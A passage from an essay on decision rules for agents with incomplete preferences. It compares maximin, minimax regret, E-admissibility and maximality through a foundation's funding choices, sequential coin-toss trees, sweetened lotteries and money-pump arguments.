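No rule can satisfy all four conditions if it also treats the functions symmetrically and respects dominance. Suppose the foundation is ranking the clinic, (10, 0), against the nurses, (4, 4). Adding 5 to every education score gives (10, 5) and (4, 9). A third project scoring (9, 4) ties with the nurses by symmetry, since it has the same two scores in the opposite order. The clinic scores higher than the third project on both functions, so it ranks above the nurses. If neither the added constant nor the new project can change the ranking, the clinic must also rank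 above the nurses on the original scores. Such reasoning leads to equal weights, which give the clinic 5 and the nurses 4, but equal weights fail when the foundation lists a function twice.

A foundation that allows preference gaps should probably give up last the condition that adding a constant to one taste's utilities leaves the choice unchanged, because the zero point is the most arbitrary part of a taste's scale. This favours minimax regret, which also handles some mixtures better than maximin does. If we replace every option on a menu with an even chance of that option or one fixed alternative, every regret halves, so minimax regret picks the corresponding option, whereas maximin's choice can change. However, how minimax regret ranks two options can depend on what else is on the menu.

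Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, denies that menu-dependence is a flaw. He argues that rational choice without definite probabilities aims at robustness, which depends on context, so it can reasonably violate the usual consistency conditions. This makes some sense of the foundation's choices. The nurses are a compromise between the clinic and the school, and without the school there is less to compromise over. The cyclic choices between a, b and c are harder to defend this way, because an agent that keeps swapping its option for one it would choose over it never stops.

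Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, identifies ambiguity with menu effects that violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent with a single function has zero regret for its top-scoring options, so adding a lower-scoring option never changes its choice. If the foundation switches from the clinic to the nurses because a school becomes available, we can infer that it has more than one function.

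Critics object that maximin depends only on the worst state, even when that state's payoffs are low whatever the agent chooses. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms lead to maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, an agent can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms. This would apply to the foundation if health scores were always far below education scores. Subtracting 20 from every health score would make health each project's lowest score, and maximin would then choose the clinic regardless of the education scores.

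### Paying not to see a coin

The most serious objections to these rules concern sequences of choices. The tree below is from Seidenfeld's *A contrast between two decision rules* (2004), with numbers from the adaptation in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010).

Event E has probability p between 0.25 and 0.75, and a fair coin toss is independent of E. The agent has four options.

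- Pay 0.4 and receive 0.4 for certain.
- Pay 0.4 for the matching bet, which pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E does not occur.
- Pay 0.4 for the opposite bet, which pays 1 in the other two cases.
- Pay only 0.35, see how the coin lands, and then choose between betting 1 on E, betting 1 against E and taking 0.4 for certain.

The matching bet is worth 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p, so it gains 0.1 after the charge. The opposite bet also gains 0.1, and the certain 0.4 gains nothing.

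An agent that sees the coin can do better by betting on E after heads and against E after tails. This plan is equivalent to the matching bet but costs 0.05 less, so the agent gains 0.15, and maximin recommends the plan at the start. But once the coin has landed heads, a bet on E is worth between 0.25 and 0.75. Because 0.25 is less than the certain 0.4, maximin now recommends taking the 0.4. It recommends the same after tails, so the agent gains only 0.05.

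Kikuti and colleagues distinguish three kinds of chooser, who fare differently.

| Chooser | What it does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sees the coin and follows its plan | 0.15 |
| Consequentialist | Foresees that it would abandon the plan, and makes the matching or opposite bet without seeing the coin | 0.10 |
| Myopic | Plans to bet, sees the coin and takes the certain 0.4 | 0.05 |

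None of the three gains depends on p. The consequentialist pays 0.4 for a bet it could have built for 0.35, so it pays 0.05 to avoid seeing the coin. The myopic agent ends up with less than another plan would have given it at every probability it considers possible.

Minimax regret has the same defect. At the start, the plan that gains 0.15 has the smallest regret. After heads, a bet on E could fall 0.5 short of a bet against it, while the certain 0.4 falls at most 0.35 short, so the agent abandons the plan and takes the 0.4. Under the Hurwicz rule with weight w on the highest score, a bet on E is worth 0.25 + 0.5w after heads, so the agent also abandons the plan if w is below 0.3. Larger weights avoid the problem in this tree, but not in general.

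The maximin agent's trouble comes from violating independence, the axiom that a preference between two options survives mixing both with the same third option. The agent prefers the certain 0.4 to a bet on E. But an even mixture of the 0.4 and a bet against E has a lowest value of 0.325, while an even mixture of the bets on and against E is worth 0.5 for certain, so the preference reverses.

### Replies and repairs

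Gilboa and colleagues defend this violation of independence. The two bets hedge each other completely, while mixing the certain 0.4 with a bet against E leaves some uncertainty. An agent can reasonably value the complete hedge, so independence has less appeal for the preferences the agent uses to fill gaps than for those it can prove to others. Gilboa and colleagues keep independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome, where no hedging can occur. This is a good reply to the complaint that the preferences are irrational when considered all at once. It is less helpful once the coin has landed, because the agent then has a bet on E and no hedge.

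A resolute agent keeps the benefit of the hedge by sticking to its plan. Kikuti and colleagues object that its later choices no longer reveal its preferences at the time, and that it has to compare complete plans at the start. This tree has only twelve plans, but the number grows quickly in larger trees. For these reasons, their algorithms assume a consequentialist agent. The first objection seems weaker for an agent whose designers write its rule, since they don't need to infer its preferences from its choices.

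The agent also changes its mind because maximin uses a different worst case for each outcome of the coin. The worst case is a p of 0.25 if the coin lands heads and the agent bets on E, and a p of 0.75 if it lands tails and the agent bets against E, but p can't have both values. The agent could make its plan match its later choice by adding distributions in which the probability of E depends on the coin. The matching bet would then have a lowest value of 0.25, and the agent would see the coin and take the certain 0.4, as planned. It would be consistent, but it would gain only 0.05, and it would have to treat the coin as possibly connected with E when it knows that it isn't.

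A related difficulty is that an agent that updates each probability distribution in its set separately may never learn. Suppose each distribution assigns a coin a different fixed bias. After a thousand tosses with 700 heads, every bias is still in the set, including those that made this result extremely unlikely. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) give each distribution a weight, so that those under which the evidence was less likely count for less, and multiply regrets by the weights. This helps an agent whose observations are informative, but not the agent in Seidenfeld's tree, because every distribution there gives heads a probability of one half and so the weights don't change.

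E-admissibility avoids the problem without any repair. Whatever p is, after heads either the bet on E or the bet against it is worth at least 0.5, so E-admissibility never permits the certain 0.4. At every p, the best plan that includes seeing the coin gains at least 0.15, so the agent always chooses to see it. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005) state more generally, in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, that a choice E-admissibility rejects at a later stage is never part of an E-admissible plan for the whole tree.

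Maximality does less well. After heads, the bet on E is worse than a certain 0.4 if p is below 0.4, and the bet against E is worse if p is above 0.6, so neither bet dominates the 0.4. An agent that applies maximality one step at a time may therefore take the 0.4 after seeing the coin and gain 0.05, although it prefers the plan that gains 0.15. Maximin would require the agent to take the 0.4 at that point.

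## Coin flips and sweetened prizes: choice among lotteries

Maximality lets the foundation fund the nurses z, with scores (4, 4), when the other options are the clinic x, with scores (10, 0), and the school y, with scores (0, 10). If the foundation can also toss a fair coin between x and y, maximality rules out the nurses, because the foundation prefers the toss, with expected scores of (5, 5), to the nurses, although it prefers neither the clinic nor the school to them. The same holds for any lottery that gives the clinic with probability λ from 0.4 to 0.6 and the school otherwise, since its expected scores (10λ, 10(1 − λ)) dominate z's.

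E-admissibility rejects z with or without the coin. More generally, adding lotteries to a menu makes the two rules agree, under some conditions on the utility set.

### Why mixing makes the two rules agree

Suppose a menu consists of finitely many options and every lottery over them. Suppose the utility set is convex, like Levi's sets of probabilities, and compact, which here means that its scores are bounded and it includes its own edges. To set ties aside again, let maximality reject an option only if another option scores higher under every function, which is how *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) defines maximality for bets. Then the undominated options are exactly the E-admissible ones.

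The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. Let m be any option on the menu. Imagine a game in which the agent names a lottery q, an opponent names a function u, and the agent's payoff is the lead of q over m, which is u(q) − u(m). The lead changes at a constant rate as we move from one lottery to another or from one function to another. The minimax theorem then implies that it doesn't matter who moves first:

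max over q of min over u of [u(q) − u(m)] = min over u of max over q of [u(q) − u(m)].

Call this common value v. It can't be negative, because the agent can always choose m itself. If v is positive, the left side gives a lottery that is better than m under every function, so m is dominated and is not best under any of them. If v is zero, the right side gives a function under which nothing on the menu is better than m, so m is E-admissible and nothing dominates it.

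For the nurses, v is 1. The fair toss beats them by one point on health, on education and on every weighted average of the two. The opponent can limit the lead of any lottery between x and y to one point by weighting the scores equally, because the lottery is then worth 5 and the nurses are worth 4.

The two rules may disagree if the utility set is not convex. Suppose the foundation scores options by health alone and by education alone, but not by any weighted average of the two. The fair toss is undominated, since neither x nor y scores at least as high as the toss on both. But x scores highest on health and y on education, so the toss scores highest on neither, and E-admissibility rejects it. If the set also includes the weighted averages, the toss ties for the highest score when health and education have equal weight.

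Adding lotteries never rules out an original option that was E-admissible. If an option scores highest under u, no lottery can beat it under u, because a lottery's score is an average of its prizes' scores. Troffaes counts this as an advantage of E-admissibility over maximality, which stops permitting bet 5 once the agent can mix bets 2 and 3. Finding all the permitted mixtures takes more computation, though. Troffaes reports that this may take up to n! linear programs for n options, or ℓ! + n − ℓ if only ℓ of the original options are E-admissible. For the six bets, that is at most 9 programs instead of 720.

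The result has several antecedents. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald showed that, under broad conditions, every admissible statistical procedure is optimal for some prior distribution or is a limit of procedures that are. In 1984, David Pearce proved that a strategy in a finite two-player game is a best reply to some belief about the opponent exactly when no mixed strategy does better against everything the opponent could do. The opponent's strategies correspond to the functions here, and beliefs about those strategies correspond to weighted averages of the functions. Walley's 1991 book contains the version for sets of probabilities. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality itself to Aumann's 1962 paper.

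### What goes wrong at the edges

The agreement can fail at the edges of the utility set for two reasons, one of which is ties. Even with lotteries added, E-admissibility permits (10, −1) alongside (10, 0), which the agent prefers. Troffaes notes that an E-admissible bet can't be inferior in this way if every state has positive probability. For a utility set, the corresponding requirement is that an option maximize some weighted average that gives every function positive weight. With finitely many functions and finitely many original options, the options that meet this requirement are exactly those that are undominated in the ordinary sense. Pearce proved the matching result for games.

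The other reason is that the utility set may be missing part of its boundary. In Schervish and colleagues' example of three bets, the first agent's set of probabilities omits the only point where the bet g ties for best. But no mixture beats g throughout the set, because it would also have to beat g at the missing point, where everything ties. So g is undominated but not E-admissible, even when every mixture is available.

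### Tossing the coin and keeping to the result

The proof treats each lottery as an option, but an agent may not have a suitable coin. Suppose the foundation has only the coin from the six bets, which lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. The toss could then be worth as little as 2.8 for health or 3 for education, so it no longer dominates the nurses. A trick due to von Neumann solves this problem. The foundation tosses the coin twice, funds the clinic after heads then tails and the school after tails then heads, and starts again after any other result. If the tosses are independent, the two projects are equally likely to be funded, whatever the coin's bias.

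After the toss, the foundation must still act on the result. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the foundation can toss again, it again prefers tossing to funding the nurses. Once there is no time for another toss, it must choose between x, y and z, and maximality permits z because the foundation has a gap between the clinic and the nurses. A foundation that applies maximality afresh after each toss could therefore end up funding the nurses, which it ranked below the toss. As with the bets on E, it can avoid this by being resolute. Under E-admissibility, it would never fund the nurses, so it would not need to commit to avoiding them.

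When z is not available, the foundation has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to simply picking x or y, because it has gaps between the toss, at (5, 5), and both projects. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. selection*, finds that picking can be better. Systematically randomising between unranked options can lead an agent through a chain of decisions that loses money, whereas deliberately selecting one of them avoids the loss. For example, an agent that tosses a coin over swapping x for y, and another over swapping y for x⁻, has one chance in four of ending up with the soured clinic. Danan finds no such loss when the agent is indifferent, which makes sense because every option in a chain of indifferent options is as good as the first.

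### Hare's sweetened prizes

So far, each choice has included a sure option that some lottery beats. A harder problem arises when both options are lotteries and the agent has a preference gap between their prizes in every state. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced this problem, now known as opaque sweetening. Let x⁺ and y⁺ be the clinic and the school with one extra point on each score. The agent chooses between these two lotteries on one fair coin.

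| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | x = (10, 0) | y = (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Sweetened | y⁺ = (1, 11) | x⁺ = (11, 1) | (6, 6) |

Every utility function values the sweetened lottery one point higher, so maximality and E-admissibility both require the agent to take it. But however the coin lands, the agent has a preference gap between the two lotteries' prizes, which are x and y⁺ on heads and y and x⁺ on tails. So it can be certain in advance that it won't prefer the sweetened lottery's prize to the other lottery's.

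Hare concludes that the agent should take the sweetened lottery. The main argument for this is stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a lottery that gives it the same chances of better prizes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) gives an example in which one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first gamble pays less if the coin lands tails, but anyone who likes money should take it, since it offers a half chance of $4 instead of $3 and a half chance of $2 instead of $1. It shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which prize. By the same reasoning, the agent should take the sweetened lottery, since it offers a half chance of x⁺ instead of x and a half chance of y⁺ instead of y.

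Stochastic dominance needs a careful definition when preferences have gaps. The usual definition requires that, for every prize, the better lottery be at least as likely to give something at least as good as that prize. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) gives an example, which he credits to Russell, where this definition gives the wrong ranking. One lottery gives (2, 2) with a probability slightly above 2/3 and otherwise (0, 0). The other gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with equal chances. The usual definition ranks the first lottery higher, although it has almost a one-third chance of a prize worse than anything in the second. The repaired definition requires that we can divide the two lotteries into parts with matching probabilities, so that each part of the better lottery has a prize at least as good as the corresponding part of the other. The sweetened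 lottery passes this test too, because we can match x⁺ with x and y⁺ with y.

Francis and Gustafsson also argue for the sweetened lottery without assuming stochastic dominance for prizes with gaps between them. They assume that preferences are transitive, that only the chances matter when the prizes involve no gaps, and that the sure-thing principle holds. By this principle, if two lotteries give the same prize in some state, the preference between them doesn't depend on what that prize is. To see that these assumptions are enough, let n be a prize of nothing, with scores (0, 0), and let there be three equally likely states.

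| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x⁺ | y⁺ | n |
| B | n | y⁺ | x⁺ |
| C | y⁺ | n | x⁺ |
| D | y⁺ | x⁺ | n |

Each lottery after the first swaps n with one other prize and leaves the remaining state alone. The agent prefers both x⁺ and y⁺ to n, so no swap involves a gap, and the agent is indifferent between each lottery and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between A and D. These give the same prize in state 3, so we can ignore that state. The agent is therefore indifferent between a lottery that gives x⁺ on heads and y⁺ on tails and one that gives y⁺ on heads and x⁺ on tails. The first gives a better prize than the plain lottery whichever way the coin lands. The second is the sweetened lottery, so the agent must prefer it to the plain one.

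### The case for permitting either lottery

Some philosophers hold that the agent may take either lottery. Miriam Schoenfield defended a principle with this result in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, and Ryan Doody has argued for a similar permission. Suppose the coin has landed but the agent hasn't seen it. Someone who had seen it and shared the agent's preferences over the prizes would not prefer the sweetened lottery, whichever way the coin had landed. On this view, the agent can defer to that better-informed person and likewise not prefer the sweetened lottery.

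Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference gives wrong answers in other cases. Suppose one lottery gives x⁺ on heads and x on tails, and another gives x on heads and x⁺ on tails. An agent who hasn't seen the coin should be indifferent between them, though someone who had seen it would not be. Or suppose the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a bet wins 1 or loses 10. The agent should not bet, even though someone who had seen the coin would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting. These cases don't refute someone who defers only about the absence of a preference, but such a person needs to explain why that attitude deserves deference when the others don't.

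Schoenfield argues instead, in terms of value, that what finally matters is the prize the agent gets. The agent knows that the sweetened lottery won't give it a better prize than it would otherwise have had, so nothing seems to require it to take that lottery. Francis and Gustafsson object that treating each gap as neutral would also require the agent to prefer a lottery whose prize is better in one state and unranked in the others. If we read Ann, Bea and Cal as three equally likely states, this leads to the same cycle as the altered Pareto principle. Doody avoids the cycle by arguing only that the agent may choose such a lottery, but Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons support a preference just as well.

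One suggestion is to count the considerations behind the prizes instead. Compared with the unsweetened lottery, the sweetened one loses 9 points of health and gains 11 of education if the coin lands heads, and gains 11 points of health and loses 9 of education if it lands tails. It gains 1 point of each on average, so both health and education favour it. The two considerations conflict in each state, which leaves no overall preference there, but they still count when comparing the lotteries.

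This seems to be the better account of agents with utility sets. Such an agent could lack a preference between the two lotteries only if some functions in its set weighed health and education differently depending on the coin. For example, a function that counts only health after heads and only education after tails gives the plain lottery 10 and the sweetened one 1. But a coin toss has no bearing on how much health matters. Letting the weights vary with the coin resembles how interval dominance compares bets 1 and 6.

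Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, report that Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz also reject the state-by-state principle. Bader objects that it conflicts with stochastic dominance. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti published a similar argument in 2008 against a principle they had formulated about lotteries with unranked parts.

### Negative Dominance

Lederman proposes a weaker principle, Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second, whatever states those prizes occur in. This permits the agent to prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one, because it prefers x⁺ to x. But the principle rules out the preference with which this section began, for a coin toss between the clinic and the school over the nurses, because the agent prefers neither project to the nurses.

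The axiom is hard to dismiss. Lederman's example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate for exchanging them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers her a fair coin toss between the two trades. On average, she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. But she will get only one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. If preferences are complete, the axiom says only that one lottery is at least as good as another when every prize in the first is at least as good as every prize in the second, which every reasonable theory accepts.

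Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, the axiom about mixtures that maximin violates. He assumes that the consumer values a lottery at its average when the prizes differ in just one kind of fruit, but he doesn't assume this for other lotteries. The pair (4, −2) means a gain of four apples and a loss of two oranges, so (0, 0) is what she has now.

| Lottery | Compared with (0, 0) |
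|---|---|
| (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4), each with probability 1/4 | Indifferent |
| (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4), each with probability 1/4 | Preferred |
| (4, −2), (−2, 4), each with probability 1/2 | Preferred |

In the first lottery, the apple prizes average to zero and so do the orange prizes, so by independence she is indifferent between the lottery and (0, 0). The second lottery adds four oranges to one prize and four apples to another, so by independence she prefers it to the first. Two of its prizes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2). The other two differ only in apples, and an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). Replacing each pair with its equivalent gives the third lottery, which she must also prefer to (0, 0). But she prefers neither of its prizes to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

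The proof still works if the consumer accepts sufficiently generous trades, as long as she has preference gaps for some pair of opposite trades like these. Lederman also extends it to consumers who are averse to risk or for whom extra fruit has diminishing value.

### Giving up one axiom or the other

Lederman explores what happens if we keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. In his theory, a lottery is worth its average if there are no gaps between its prizes, and stochastic dominance holds for all lotteries. The consumer then prefers an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) to what she has, but does not prefer an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4), although both average (1, 1). He proves that the theory is consistent, but he hasn't found a simple utility formula for it. The usual explanation for violating independence, that people care about the worst that could happen, doesn't fit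 these cases, so he thinks these violations need a new justification. Some of the artificial agents that Thornley proposes would also violate independence, for different reasons.

One can also keep both axioms by enlarging the utility set to include every function that never falls as either kind of fruit increases. One such function assigns 1 to any outcome that leaves the consumer with at least as many apples and oranges as she has now, and 0 to any other. It assigns 1 to (0, 0) and 0 to the toss between the trades, so she no longer has to prefer the toss. But it also assigns 0 to any lottery that is certain to leave her with fewer apples or fewer oranges, and a half to an even chance of losing one apple or gaining a thousand. She would then have a gap between that gamble and keeping what she has, even though the gamble involves only apples and she was originally unsure only about exchanging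 apples for oranges.

A foundation that cares about balance for its own sake can use a smaller version of this repair by adding a third function that gives 1 to any project with at least 4 points on both scores and 0 to the others. The nurses then rank highest under that function, so the toss does not dominate them. E-admissibility also permits the nurses, so the two rules still agree about them. Without such a function, the foundation prefers the toss and violates Negative Dominance.

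Francis and Gustafsson think it is reasonable to violate Negative Dominance. In their example, someone can take a job at $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the certain job is better on both counts if she values money and vacation linearly. Yet she may not prefer it to either package in the gamble. They object that Negative Dominance gives weight to whether one prize is preferred overall, beyond the considerations that make it preferred. This criticism is fair if the agent values each consideration linearly, but the axiom is appealing because she will receive one whole package, not an average of two.

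Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps themselves. Suppose there is a gap between an artist's life and a banker's life, and two lotteries affect two people.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | One is an artist, the other a banker | The two swap careers |
| Second | Both are slightly better-off artists | Both are bankers |

Both lotteries give each person a half chance of each career, but the second offers a slightly better artist's life. It therefore seems better for both people and so better overall. But two artists or two bankers are unranked against one of each, so no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, and so by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better. If Negative Dominance is right, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall, the two lives can't be unranked.

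Tarsney and colleagues think that the most natural response for someone who believes in gaps is to reject Negative Dominance, especially if a gap means that it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is correct. Scores like the foundation's also support rejecting it. If the artist's life scores (10, 0), its improved version (11, 1) and the banker's life (0, 10), the first lottery gives the two people a combined (10, 10) however the coin lands, while the second gives (22, 2) or (0, 20), an average of (11, 11). As Tarsney and colleagues point out, this response also rules out the view that an agent may defer to what it would prefer after seeing the coin.

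## A trade that ends in a loss: breaking ties between undominated options

Suppose the foundation has agreed to fund the clinic x, with scores (10, 0). A contractor offers to instead build the school y, with scores (0, 10). If the foundation accepts, the contractor will offer to replace the school with the soured clinic x⁻, with scores (9, −1). The foundation knows about both offers from the start. Maximality permits the first swap because there is a gap between x and y, and the second because there is a gap between y and x⁻. If the foundation accepts both offers, it ends up with a clinic one point worse on each score than the one it could have kept.

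Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money pump is a series of trades through which an agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. This one works only if there is a preference gap, because a foundation indifferent between x and y would refuse the second swap.

The contractor can repeat the two offers, taking a point off each of the clinic's scores every time. After nine rounds the foundation has a clinic with scores (1, −9). The pump then stops, because the foundation prefers the school to a clinic with scores (0, −10). A local gap therefore limits the loss, but with global gaps like those Thornley proposes, the trades could go on indefinitely.

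### Permitted but not forced

The foundation's preferences don't require it to make either swap. It may keep the clinic, or accept the school and stop there. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, so this one is non-forcing. The pump is also a poor way to make money, since the foundation may keep the school, and the contractor will then have only traded one good project for another.

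Gustafsson still thinks that an agent that makes both swaps has made a mistake, and he argues that the mistake is the first swap. He holds that only the options still available should matter, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. By the second choice, x is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost, and neither y nor x⁻ is an irrational choice. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first swap is irrational even for an agent that would have kept the school. He generalizes this to a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with a soured version of that option and could not leave it with anything it prefers to the original.

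Precaution stops the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build a forcing pump. The foundation again starts with x. The contractor makes up to four offers and stops as soon as the foundation accepts one.

| Offer | Project | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x⁻ | (9, −1) |
| 2 | x⁻⁻ | (8, −2) |
| 3 | y | (0, 10) |
| 4 | y⁻ | (−1, 9) |

The foundation has a preference gap between x and y⁻, so it might take either at the fourth offer. Declining y at the third offer could therefore leave it with y⁻, but not with anything it prefers to y, so precaution requires it to accept y. The second offer is then in effect a choice between x⁻⁻ and y, and the foundation might again take either. Declining the first offer could therefore leave it with x⁻⁻, which is worse than x⁻, but not with anything better than x⁻. So precaution requires the foundation to accept x⁻, although it could have kept x by declining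 every offer.

Declining all four offers never goes against the foundation's preferences. The foundation is forced into the loss because, at the third offer, it must guard against taking y⁻ just after turning down y. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it would break the tie safely. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, and that if abandoning the tie-breaker would be irrational, then separability is false. His case against preference gaps therefore depends heavily on separability. Someone who thinks that having just turned down y is a good reason not to settle for y⁻ can reject his conclusion.

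### Two trees and several tie-breakers

A way of choosing between unranked options is usually called a tie-breaker, though options with a preference gap between them are not tied. A good tie-breaker should avoid losses without missing gains, so we need a second tree to check for missed gains. The foundation again starts with x and may swap it for y, but it may then swap y for the sweetened clinic x⁺, with scores (11, 1). If the foundation keeps x, it misses the gain from x to x⁺.

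The table shows where the foundation could end up. In every row but the last, the foundation considers one swap at a time and does not look ahead.

| Tie-breaker | First tree (x, y, x⁻) | Second tree (x, y, x⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order x⁺, x, y, x⁻ | x | x |
| Fixed order x⁻, y, x, x⁺ | x⁻ | y |
| Stay with the status quo | x | x |
| Toss a fair coin at each gap | x (1/2), y (1/4), x⁻ (1/4) | x (1/2), y (1/4), x⁺ (1/4) |
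| Levi's rule, with the lowest score as second test | x or y | x or x⁺ |
| Refuse anything worse than an option already turned down | x or y | x, y or x⁺ |
| Pick an undominated plan and stick to it | x or y | y or x⁺ |

Under the status quo rule, which Thornley associates with Bewley (2002) and with Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), an agent gives up what it has only for something it prefers. No series of such swaps can leave it worse off, but in the second tree it misses x⁺ even if it looks ahead. The foundation can foresee that if it accepted the school, the school would become the status quo, and it would then decline x⁺ because of the preference gap. So it compares x with y and keeps x.

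John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that they assume roughly this rule and an agent that looks only one step ahead, so their conclusion does not extend to gaps in general. As another drawback of the rule, Thornley notes that some menus have no obvious status quo. For example, a foundation that has not yet funded anything prefers both x and y to doing nothing, so the rule requires it to choose one but does not determine which.

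### A fixed order completes the preferences or contradicts itself

The first fixed order in the table ranks every option above those it is preferred to. The agent picks x over y but y over x⁻, so making x one point worse changes its choice, and its behaviour no longer shows the preference gap.

The second order puts x⁻ first. The agent applies this order only to undominated options, so it never picks x⁻ when x is available. But it picks y over x, x⁻ over y, and x over x⁻, which is a cycle. It also violates contraction consistency, because it rejects x⁻ as dominated and picks y from all three options, but picks x⁻ if x is removed.

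Every deterministic tie-breaker has one of these two defects. Suppose an agent picks exactly one option from every finite menu, and its choices satisfy contraction consistency. Say that v beats w if the agent picks v from the menu of v and w. One of any two options then beats the other, and by contraction consistency, the agent's pick from a larger menu beats every other option on it.

This relation is also transitive. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. From the menu of a, b and c, the agent cannot pick b, because b would then have to beat a, and it cannot pick c, because c would have to beat b. So it picks a, which means that a beats c. The agent's choices therefore come from a single ranking without ties. If the agent never picks a dominated option, this ranking agrees with all its strict preferences and so completes them. A tie-breaker that avoids completing the preferences must violate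 contraction consistency.

If we read preferences off reliable choices, as Thornley does, a deterministic tie-breaker gives an agent either complete preferences or cyclic ones.

In the first tree, an agent that uses the second order can avoid the loss by looking ahead. It would foresee that accepting the school leads to x⁻, and would keep x. But in a longer tree it takes a loss even if it looks ahead, as Gustafsson shows for agents with cyclic preferences in general. Suppose the foundation holds x and can accept one of three offers, made in this order: a slightly soured clinic with scores (9.5, −0.5), then x⁻, then y. If it reached the last offer, it would take y over x. At the second offer, its choice would therefore be between x⁻ and y, and it would take x⁻. At the first, its choice is therefore between (9.5, −0.5) and x⁻. It prefers (9.5, −0.5), so it accepts, and loses half a point on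 each score although it could have kept x. Unlike in the single-souring pump, the agent's tie-breaker leaves it no other choice.

### Random choice and near-copies

An agent that chooses at random has no ranking for an observer to find. But tossing a coin at each swap exposes it to the kind of loss that Danan found. Looking ahead doesn't rule this out, because accepting the school and then tossing a coin has expected scores of (4.5, 4.5), and the foundation has a preference gap between that and the clinic's (10, 0). The foundation prefers a single toss between x and y at the start, with expected scores of (5, 5), to accepting the school and then tossing, so it would do better to toss once over complete plans.

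Uniform random choice among undominated options is also sensitive to how many similar options are on the menu. If the foundation chooses between x and y this way, it funds a clinic half the time. Now suppose the clinic could go on any of nine streets, and each street farther from the hospital lowers the health score by 0.1 and raises the education score by 0.1. The nine clinics score (10, 0), (9.9, 0.1) and so on down to (9.2, 0.8). No option dominates another, so the foundation funds a clinic nine times out of ten. The expected scores shift from (5, 5) to (8.64, 1.36), though the foundation has learned nothing about the relative importance of health and education. Anyone who can add undominated options to the menu can therefore change the probabilities.

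A small difference between copies can change the chance of choosing a clinic. If the only copy of the clinic scores (9.9, −0.1), it is dominated, and the chance remains one half. If it scores (9.9, 0.1), the chance rises to two thirds. The foundation could group similar projects and draw a group first, but it would then need a rule for which projects belong together.

The foundation could also draw one of its utility functions at random and pick the top option under that function. Adding near-copies then makes no difference in this example, because x is still best for health and y for education. But if the foundation draws again for each swap, it may draw education at the first choice and health at the second, and end up with x⁻. Keeping the first draw avoids this loss, but the foundation then acts on a single complete ranking until it draws again.

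### Levi's second test

Levi's second test, security, breaks ties among E-admissible options. Suppose the foundation puts its two scores on a common scale, considers every weighted average of them, and measures security by the lowest score. E-admissibility permits both options at each choice in the pump, so only security can rule one out. The school's lowest score is 0 and the soured clinic's is −1, so the foundation keeps the school. At the first choice, x and y tie on security, and the foundation may take either.

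The two tests together can still cause a loss. Suppose the foundation has agreed to fund the nurses' project, z, with scores (4, 4), and may swap it for x or y. E-admissibility rejects z, so the foundation must swap. It is then offered z⁻, a worse version of the nurses' project with scores (3, 3). Compared only with whichever of x or y the foundation now holds, z⁻ is E-admissible, and its lowest score is 3 rather than 0, so the second test requires the foundation to accept it. The foundation ends up with z⁻, having given up z.

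A foundation that looked ahead would see that both swaps lead to z⁻ and would keep z. The loss arises because the combined rule violates contraction consistency. It permits choosing x from the menu of x, y and z, but not from the menu of x and z. Neither E-admissibility nor a ranking by lowest score violates contraction consistency on its own.

### Using the past to break ties

The remaining rules in the table let earlier options affect later choices. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. His counterexample is an agent with preference gaps whose policy is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. A foundation with this policy that swaps x for y has turned down x, so it refuses x⁻.

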